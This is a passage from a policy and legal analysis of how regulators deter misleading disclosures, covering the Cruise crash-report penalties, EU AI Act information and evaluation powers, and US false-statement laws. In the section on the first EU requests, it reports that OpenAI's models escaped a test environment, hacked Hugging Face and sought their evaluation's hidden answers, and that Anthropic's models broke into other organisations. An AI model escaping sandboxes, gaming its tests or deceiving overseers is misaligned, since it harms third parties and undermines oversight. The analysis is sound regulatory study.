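| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete one-day and ten-day reports |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution | False record in a federal investigation |

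The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. The commission had also cited a law that allows fines of up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day as a separate offence, which would explain why Fortune (2024) reported a possible fine of $1.5 million. But that law applies only where no other penalty exists, and taxi companies have their own, lower scale of fines.

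NHTSA's *Consent Order* also gave the agency more information to check. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. Suppose Cruise had expected that admitting the dragging would cost it $100 million in delayed expansion, with p at 0.8 as before. If these fines were the only extra penalty for hiding it, the authorities would have to detect about 78 per cent of such omissions to deter them. If concealment also led to a suspension worth another $100 million, they would have to detect only 40 per cent.

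That second figure applies only if a company that reports the crash fully would keep its permit. If the DMV would have suspended the permit anyway, the prospect of suspension gives the company a reason to keep quiet. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, the department acted both because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It did not say whether either ground would have been enough by itself. A regulator that wants to encourage disclosure should treat the two grounds separately, for instance by promising a shorter suspension to a company that reports the danger itself.

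The suspension had other advantages over a fine. The DMV imposed it 22 days after the crash, whereas the criminal case took more than a year. The suspension also stopped Cruise from carrying paying passengers without a driver anywhere in California, because the company's CPUC authority depended on the DMV permit. Volkswagen faced similar pressure when regulators withheld approval for its new diesels, but Cruise lost permission for a service it was already running.

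The DMV could reverse the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the crash, show that it had fixed the software, and say why it had not shared complete data at the start. Because a suspension can be reversed, it is fairer than a large fine when the facts are in dispute, although a business may not survive a long suspension. For frontier developers, which generally need no permit, the nearest equivalent would be a power to restrict sales of a model.

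### Why the robotaxi business closed

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other city too, telling NHTSA that it wanted to rebuild public trust and that no new incident had prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer (Autoblog, 2024), and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

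In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described GM as using its full corporate weight to revive the robotaxi project. But that December, GM announced that it would stop funding the business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition.

The failure to disclose probably contributed to the closure by making Cruise lose its managers, its permit and a year in which its rival Waymo kept growing. The software fault alone would have been less damaging, since within a month of the crash Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car still. However, the DMV might have suspended Cruise for dragging someone even if the company had reported everything at once. Cruise was also losing money heavily before the crash, and GM might have closed it anyway. The whole $10 billion therefore can't be attributed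 to the incomplete report.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's staff intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It argued mainly that concealment would have made little sense, since Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials, who could easily have told the DMV.

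This is a good argument that there was no plan to hide the dragging from everyone, but it is weaker against the possibility that some employees noticed the DMV had missed it and decided to say nothing. Several people told Quinn Emanuel they had heard of colleagues who were relieved after the meeting, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel argues that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier intention to deceive. That's true, but employees who knew that a regulator had the wrong impression could have corrected it that afternoon.

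The review also has limits as evidence. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, and some laid-off Cruise employees declined to speak to the firm. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Even so, the CPUC relied on it and declined San Francisco's request for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The review is more believable than a simple denial because it includes much that embarrassed Cruise, but a company's own law firm should not be the final authority on the company's intent.

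Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for the crime of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years, including a compliance programme and annual reports. They took into account that Cruise had published the review, shared some privileged documents, and no longer employed the people it held responsible.

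The two conclusions do not quite contradict each other. The criminal charge concerned the written report, whereas the review's finding on intent, as Cruise summarised it, covered the oral briefings on 3 October. An intention to "influence" an investigation may also be easier to prove than a plan to deceive. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial, and no court has tested the evidence in this case.

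### Penalties without proof of intent

Prosecutors would have struggled to punish the ten-day report under a law that covers only knowing deception, because the paralegal who wrote it did not know about the dragging and the employees who knew did not read it. American courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different employees knew to show that a company acted knowingly. If prosecutors can't, a company gains some protection by separating the people who write its reports from the people who investigate its accidents, even unintentionally.

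The civil rules avoided this problem. A company that deals with the California Public Utilities Commission must never mislead it, and the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that leaving out essential facts can break this rule even without intent. NHTSA likewise asked for specific details and could penalise Cruise because they were missing. The agency asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging, but the duty was to file a complete report. By contrast, the good-faith defence in Illinois's AI law might protect a developer that filed an incomplete report, provided the report was reasonable.

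One objection to penalising companies without proof of intent is that they often know little in the first hours after an accident. They might delay reporting until they were certain, or send officials too much data to avoid being accused of omissions. A reporting form can reduce both risks by listing the facts that matter, allowing "not yet known" as an answer, and setting a deadline for corrections. Cruise would still have been at fault under such a system, because its engineers knew about the dragging almost 11 hours before it filed the first report.

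The omission in the written report mattered even though NHTSA already had the video and its officials learned of the dragging by watching it. An agency that receives hundreds of reports cannot study every recording, and it needs written descriptions to search and compare crashes. An AI developer would create the same problem on a larger scale if it gave a regulator millions of lines of test logs without pointing out the one dangerous result.

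Tesla has since faced a court dispute about crash data. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software, and awarded about $243 million against it. The victims' lawyers had accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the car, which their expert then recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought it had the data. The jury ruled on the car and Tesla's responsibility for the crash, so the verdict did not settle whether Tesla had hidden anything. A rule against knowing deception would not cover a company that sincerely believed it had no data, but a duty to make a reasonable search before answering could.

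## The EU AI Act: powers, fines and the first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Act comes close to imposing such a duty on frontier developers, because the European Commission can fine them for negligently giving misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office can also demand the same access to a model that the developer's own staff have. But it can inspect premises only for certain products, not for the models behind them.

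The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, from AI systems, which are products built on models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is a model and ChatGPT is a system. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act applies to any company that puts either on the EU market, including companies outside the EU. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties began in 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the Commission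 could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026.

### Information requests and fines

The European Commission can demand any document the Act requires a developer to write about a model, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 91* of the Act requires each request to set a deadline, specify what the Commission wants and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Unlike in antitrust cases, the Commission has only one kind of request, and the developer must answer it.

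The company's authorised representatives must supply the information. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently:

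- broken the Act's rules on models;
- failed to answer a request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for a misleading answer is therefore the same as for the violation it might hide. Under EU antitrust law, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is only a tenth of the maximum for the violation.

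The negligence standard would probably have covered Cruise's second crash report, whose author did not know about the dragging, although the company's lawyers did. Anthropic is a harder case because in June 2026 it did not yet know about its models' break-ins. If the Commission had already been able to ask about them, a fine for a sincere but wrong answer would have depended on whether a careful company would have reviewed its test sessions before replying. Article 101 sets no standard for how thorough a search must be.

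It is also unclear whether a developer can be punished for misleading information that it volunteers, for example in the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold with it before sending a request. Article 101 covers anyone who "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", without requiring that the information be a reply to a request. But the same clause begins with requests under Article 91, so a court might apply it only to replies to those requests. The safest course for officials is to repeat any important question in a formal request, even if the developer has already answered it informally.

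Neither Article 91 nor the article on evaluations lets officials question a developer's employees about a model the way antitrust inspectors can during a raid. Officials instead get written answers, which the company has had time to prepare.

### Testing the model with staff-level access

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself to check the developer's compliance, but only if the information it has gathered through requests is insufficient. That condition does not apply when it evaluates one of the most advanced models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, which it can do in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

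The Commission must announce these evaluations by sending the developer a request that gives its reasons and a deadline, so the developer has time to prepare, as drug factories did when the FDA announced its visits. The evaluations are more useful for finding out what a model can do than for catching staff committing forgery.

The Act mentions access through an online interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, goes much further. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and for access to the computers that run the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

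Staff-level access addresses a weakness in the outside testing that METR and others do. Testers who use a public interface usually get a model with its safeguards on, so when it refuses a dangerous question, they learn little about whether it could answer without them. A developer's own researchers can often use a version without those safeguards. The weights are even more useful to an evaluator, because officials with a copy could run the model on their own machines, where the developer could not watch or interfere.

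Developers have good reason to worry about sharing model weights, since anyone who steals them can use the model without paying for its training. The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission should not demand the weights when it can answer its question through an interface. Outside experts must also maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

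The developer must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. Without this rule, a developer could grant access but allow so few questions an hour that officials could never finish their tests. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity in advance. "Other constraints" might include terms of use that forbid certain tests. The rule might also cover a developer that supplies the model but withholds its best harness. The Commission can name the tools it wants in its decision, but only if it knows they exist.

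The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the officials' questions would learn what they suspected and could prepare the model for the next test, as Volkswagen prepared its cars.

If the logs are switched off, the developer has no record with which to challenge a result it considers wrong. The Commission should therefore keep a full record and show the developer the relevant parts if it relies on them. Officials also need a way to confirm that logging has stopped and that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. The regulation contains no procedure for checking either. A developer that secretly supplied a safer version would probably have failed to give access to "the general-purpose AI model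 concerned", which carries the same maximum fine as a false answer.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This is much closer to the Gujarat experiment than to the Illinois audits, because the regulator chooses the evaluator. But many of the people best able to test a frontier model have recently worked for a frontier developer. The regulation does not automatically bar experts with such contracts, so the Commission can still appoint them if there are few other candidates.

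### Signed documents and reopened cases

Developers must sign the documents they submit in these procedures with a qualified electronic signature, which ties a file to a person whose identity an approved provider has checked. The signature makes it hard for a company to deny that it sent a document or to alter the document later, but it doesn't verify that the contents are true. Under Article 101, only the company can be fined, whereas the managers of IAV, Volkswagen's engineering partner, risked prosecution if they knowingly signed a false certificate.

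If part of a file is unusable, or the Commission cannot verify its signature, the Commission treats the file as not received and gives the sender a chance to fix it. This prevents a developer from meeting a deadline by sending unusable files.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. It must also be clear and no longer than 50 pages, which makes it harder to hide a damaging fact, although supporting evidence in annexes does not count towards the limit.

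If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if it based that decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that lies successfully therefore can't be sure the matter is over, because any employee who knows the truth could still reveal it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, compared with three for a false answer in an antitrust case. A new request or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court.

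In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This power is the closest thing in the Act to California's suspension of Cruise's permits. It requires an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, so a false answer alone would probably not be enough.

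The rules on access to the Commission's file could discourage informants. A developer facing a fine can have a limited number of outside lawyers and experts read the unredacted documents. These readers are not allowed to share what they learn, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm. But the regulation treats anyone who voluntarily supplies a document as having agreed to this access, and the promise of confidentiality may not reassure a worried employee.

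### Inspections and retention orders for AI systems

In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over AI systems. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It alone also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

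For these systems, the European Union's *Article 75a* closely follows the antitrust rules on inspections. Officials have the same powers to enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and national police and judges have the same role.

The office can use these powers before it formally opens an investigation, so it does not have to alert the company by announcing one. Before each inspection, it must inform the national authority where the company or its legal representative is based. As the FDA found in India, each additional office that knows the date could leak it.

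The Commission still wants two of the AI Office's powers for its antitrust work. The office can inspect remotely, and it can order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. An order limited to particular datasets, test results and dates would avoid the privacy problems of the ChatGPT case.

The office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that resists an inspection, ignores a formal request or gives incomplete answers to inspectors. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that is about €4.1 million a day.

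For these systems, a company may face a heavier fine for refusing to answer than for answering falsely. Disobeying a formal decision, including a retention order, carries a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, while supplying misleading information in reply to a request carries a maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million. The office could argue that a false reply also disobeys the decision that demanded it, but the amendment expressly sets the lower maximum for misleading replies.

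| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Always compulsory | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Technical access | Up to staff level, including weights | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Inspections and seals | No express power | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Retention orders | No express power | Yes |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
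| Maximum fine for breaking the rules | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation expressly allows the Commission to impose a daily penalty on a model developer, although Article 101 refers to the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment" and the regulation sets time limits for such payments.

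### Can inspectors look for evidence about a model?

The inspection and retention powers apply when the AI Office supervises the AI systems assigned to it, and their wording does not extend them to models as such. A developer that sold access to a model but built no product on it could face requests and evaluations, but apparently not an inspection.

For a company like OpenAI, an investigation of the chatbot is harder to separate from one of the model, because much of what matters about ChatGPT also concerns the model inside it. Inspectors investigating the chatbot may examine any material relevant to their task, which could include the model's safety tests. The amendment lets the office use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, so evidence from the inspection could probably support a case about the model.

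That would not justify using a suspicion about a product as a pretext. A court could annul the AI Office's inspection decision, as happened to the Commission in the Deutsche Bahn case. Models that a developer uses only internally are a further difficulty, since there may be no product on the market to inspect.

The larger limitation is that officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". They cannot seal a server room in the United States, where most leading developers have their main offices and probably keep most of their records. At a European branch, inspectors could demand data that the local staff can reach, wherever the servers are, but staff who handle only sales and legal work may have no access to training logs or test results. Remote inspection could help, but the amendment does not specify how it would work without the company's cooperation.

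Like the FDA abroad, the Commission therefore has to rely mainly on controlling access to its market, and it can restrict sales of a model in the EU. This threat is strong against a developer that openly refuses to cooperate, but weaker against one that appears to cooperate, because the Commission must first discover that something is wrong.

### How many deceptions must the Commission catch?

If a developer with a turnover of €30 billion has broken the rules, and an honest answer would certainly lead to the maximum fine, honesty costs it €900 million. If the violation concerns a model and the Commission can add a second maximum fine for the misleading answer, a failed deception costs €1.8 billion. The Commission must then catch more than half of deceptions to deter them. If the violation concerns a system, the second fine is at most €300 million, so a failed deception costs at most €1.2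 billion and the Commission must catch more than 75 per cent.

| Case | Fine for the violation | Extra fine for misleading | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with separate ceilings | €900 million | €900 million | 50% |
| Model, with one shared ceiling | €900 million | None | 100% |
| Model, shared ceiling, milder violation | €300 million | €600 million | 33% |
| System | €900 million | €300 million | 75% |
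| System, banned practice | €2,100 million | €300 million | 88% |

The table includes a shared ceiling because it is uncertain whether the Commission can add the two fines for a model. Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding 3 %" and then lists four kinds of conduct, leaving unclear whether the limit applies to each kind or to all four together. The plural "fines" and the separate entry for misleading information support adding them. The Commission's practice in merger cases does too, since it treated Facebook's two false statements as two infringements. But the article has only one ceiling and requires fines to be proportionate, and a court may be reluctant to read a penalty clause broadly.

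If a single ceiling covers both the original violation and the lie, the apparently tough rule for models fails in the worst cases, because a developer that already expects the maximum fine risks no further fine by lying. The rule for systems would then deter lying better, despite its lower ceiling for lies, because a separate paragraph gives misleading answers their own ceiling. The Commission might avoid the problem by punishing a false answer in a separate decision, as it did with IFF's deleted messages, but a court could still object to the total. Legislators could fix the problem more simply by stating that the fine for misleading information is added to any other fine.

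Deterrence also depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers. IFF paid only 15 per cent of the maximum for deleting messages. If a developer expected a fine of €900 million for its violation and 15 per cent of the maximum for misleading the Commission, the chance of detection would have to be 87 per cent to deter it from lying, even if the two fines had separate ceilings. The developer would have more reason to lie if an honest answer could lead the Commission to restrict the model, because the lost sales might cost more than any fine.

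The AI Office's ability to catch even half of all deceptions depends partly on its staff. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The July amendment promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. The office can hire outside experts and, for AI systems, recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. Still, 40 people is a small staff to supervise the safety of every advanced model on the EU market.

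### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test involved incidents the companies had disclosed themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models, including Sol, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were looking for the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations.

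In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

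Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. A formal request makes it clear that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer.

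The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, takes this list from an article that cites a Commission spokesperson.

Some of these answers are easier to check than others. European organisations can tell the Commission whether anyone broke into their systems, although two of Anthropic's three victims did not know until Anthropic told them. The number of incidents is harder to verify because two honest companies could report very different totals, depending on how they define an incident and how thoroughly they search their logs. The Commission would get a more useful answer if it defined the term, gave the dates it wanted covered and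 asked which test sessions the company had searched and how. If the company later turned out to have missed an incident, either side could then show whether it had searched carefully.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

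None of these reports accuses either company of misleading the Commission. A company that volunteers documents has to guess what officials will ask, so the documents can be insufficient simply because they do not answer those questions. The reported proceedings would concern how the companies assessed and controlled the risks of their tests.

Other developers will watch how the Commission treats the two companies' openness. OpenAI reported the incident under the Act, though Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old test sessions, and they might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Article 101 contains no fixed discount for companies that report themselves, but it requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality and any commitments the company has made, which allows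 leniency but does not guarantee it. If Anthropic received the same fine as a company that had waited for investigators to find the evidence, other developers would have less reason to search their logs.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Evaluating the models would show what they can do now, but the Commission needs the original logs to establish what happened during a test in April.

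### Does the Act cover testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence regardless of what they told the Commission. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

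The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model the developer had not yet released. The exemption lets researchers experiment without first meeting the rules for finished products, and developers need to run dangerous tests to discover dangerous abilities. A company that feared a fine whenever a test went wrong might run fewer tests.

The Commission has at least two replies. First, the exemption covers testing before release, so it may not protect further tests of a model already on sale. Whether this helps the Commission depends on which versions were involved and when each company released them. Second, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. That duty would have little effect if everything a developer did during development were exempt.

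The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The models broke into real companies' systems, but the phrase normally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at either company planned these attacks. The argument about risks from development seems stronger to me than one based on this exclusion, though no court appears to have ruled on either.

The dispute also affects what the companies have to tell the Commission, which may request only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. If the exemption covers a test, a developer could argue that it need not answer questions about it. The Commission could reply that the results still matter for judging the risk assessment of a model the developer later sold. A developer that relies on the exemption should say so in its answer and identify what it has left out, so that the Commission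 can challenge the refusal. If the developer doesn't disclose the omission, officials may never learn about the test.

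## American laws against false statements by frontier developers

In the United States, the penalty for lying about AI depends heavily on whether the lie is told to a federal or a state agency. An employee who lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, while a company that tells the same lie to a California agency risks a civil fine of at most $1 million under the state's AI law. Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so federal prosecutors rely on general offences that apply to every industry.

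### Three federal crimes

| Section of Title 18 | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Making a false statement or concealing an important fact in a federal matter | Knowingly and wilfully | 5 years (8 if terrorism is involved) |
| 1505 | Obstructing a pending proceeding before a federal agency, or an inquiry by Congress | Corruptly, meaning with an improper purpose, or by threats or force | 5 years (8 if terrorism is involved) |
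| 1519 | Destroying, altering or falsifying records | Knowingly, and intending to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |

A company convicted of one of these crimes can be fined up to $500,000, or twice what it gained or others lost.

Section 1001 applies even if the speaker is not under oath and the agency had no power to demand an answer. The statement must be capable of influencing the agency, but it need not deceive anyone. A jury convicted Martha Stewart partly under this section and section 1505, and she served five months in prison.

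Half-truths are harder to prosecute than outright lies, because courts generally treat silence about a fact as concealment under section 1001 only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it. If a developer gave an agency a genuine test score and left out a higher one, prosecutors would probably need to point to a rule or a question that called for both. Section 1505 is broader, because Congress defined "corruptly" to include making misleading statements and withholding information. But it requires a pending proceeding, and an informal inquiry may not qualify.

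Congress added section 1519 in 2002, after the Arthur Andersen scandal. It covers people who destroy records because they expect a federal investigation, even if none has begun. Cruise accepted responsibility for an offence under this section after filing an incomplete crash report. None of the three sections requires a company to run a test or create a record.

### Federal and state recipients

Frontier developers already make many statements to federal bodies. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes an inquiry into companion chatbots that the Federal Trade Commission opened in September 2025. The agency used its power to compel companies to answer, so a deliberate lie in reply could be a crime under section 1001 and probably under section 1505.

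Section 1001 can also cover voluntary statements. A developer that knowingly lied to federal officials about a model's abilities during talks under the government's nominally voluntary framework could therefore face prosecution. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that such steps have made the framework compulsory in practice. However, the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what developers must disclose, and a half-truth would be hard to prosecute.

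These crimes may not cover a report to a state, because they apply only to matters within federal jurisdiction. Courts have applied section 1001 to lies told to state agencies running federally funded or supervised programmes, but California's AI law is not such a programme. The state may forward incident reports to the federal government, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer's original statement concerned a federal matter.

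### What the three state laws forbid

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of three similar state laws. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 copy much of its wording. All three apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They impose further duties on "large" developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

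Each act bans frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models, or about how they manage those risks. Large developers are also banned from misleading anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

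| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Who must not mislead about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who must not mislead about following their framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
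| Exception | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable |
| Records to keep | Redacted information, for 5 years | Redacted information, for 5 years | Redacted information, for 5 years; audit report for longer |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who enforces the ban | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

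Unlike the federal crimes, the state bans do not require proof that the company knew its statement was false. The exception protects a developer only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so an honest but careless claim can break the law. This is close to the negligence standard in the EU's AI Act. According to the National Law Review, an earlier New York text covered only statements that a developer knew were false or misleading, but it expressly included omissions from documents produced under the act. The current version is easier to enforce against a careless company. An omission can still make a statement misleading, but the attorney general must identify that statement.

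The bans also don't cover false claims about ordinary product defects or about models trained with less computing power than the threshold. A developer that learned to build a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold could make false claims about it without breaking SB 53. Outsiders may not know whether a model is above the threshold. When California's technology department recommends updates to the definitions, the state requires it to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

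### A million dollars in proportion

A $1 million penalty equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and less than 18 minutes for one that earns $30 billion. The EU could fine the larger developer up to about $900 million. The ban on false statements also applies to frontier developers too small to count as "large", but they face no civil penalty for breaking it under any of the three acts.

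In the earlier Illinois example, where admitting a broken framework would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, the state had to detect about 78 per cent of lies. With California's ceiling of $1 million per violation, it would have to detect about 79 per cent. California's bill originally set the ceiling at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That ceiling would still have required a detection rate of about 73 per cent, so the cut made less difference than it appears. The same late changes to the bill added the good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes a similar cut in New York, where the ceilings had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

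None of the three acts defines how many violations a developer commits if it repeats one false claim in many documents. If a court counted 100 violations, the possible penalty for lying in California would rise to $100 million, and the detection rate needed to deter lying would fall to about 40 per cent. A court might well consider that penalty excessive for a single lie.

### Documents without inspections

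The three state laws rely on documents that the developer writes. None of them gives officials a right to test a model, copy its weights or enter a developer's offices. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. State attorneys general can usually subpoena documents in an investigation, but they need a reason to start one and must know what to ask for.

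California's SB 53 imposes a much narrower duty to keep records than the rules for drug factories do. A developer must keep for five years any information it removes from a published document, but the act does not expressly require it to keep the test logs behind a published summary. A developer that deleted those logs before anyone suspected a problem would probably not break the act, although an investigator would then have little to check the summary against.

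New York has more room to strengthen its system because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The required items mostly concern ownership and contact details, but the office can require more information. Illinois has a similar filing, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to correct false information.

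The states also require incident reports, but define an incident narrowly. In most cases, someone must have been hurt or a catastrophic risk must have caused harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the definition by removing some incidents that caused no harm. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 injured nobody, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them under SB 53, even though the European Commission later asked about them.

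California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This standard prevents a company from postponing its report until it reaches a formal conclusion, but does not require it to search its logs for incidents it has not noticed.

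### Protection for employees who report

Because officials see so little directly, they depend heavily on employees. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it.

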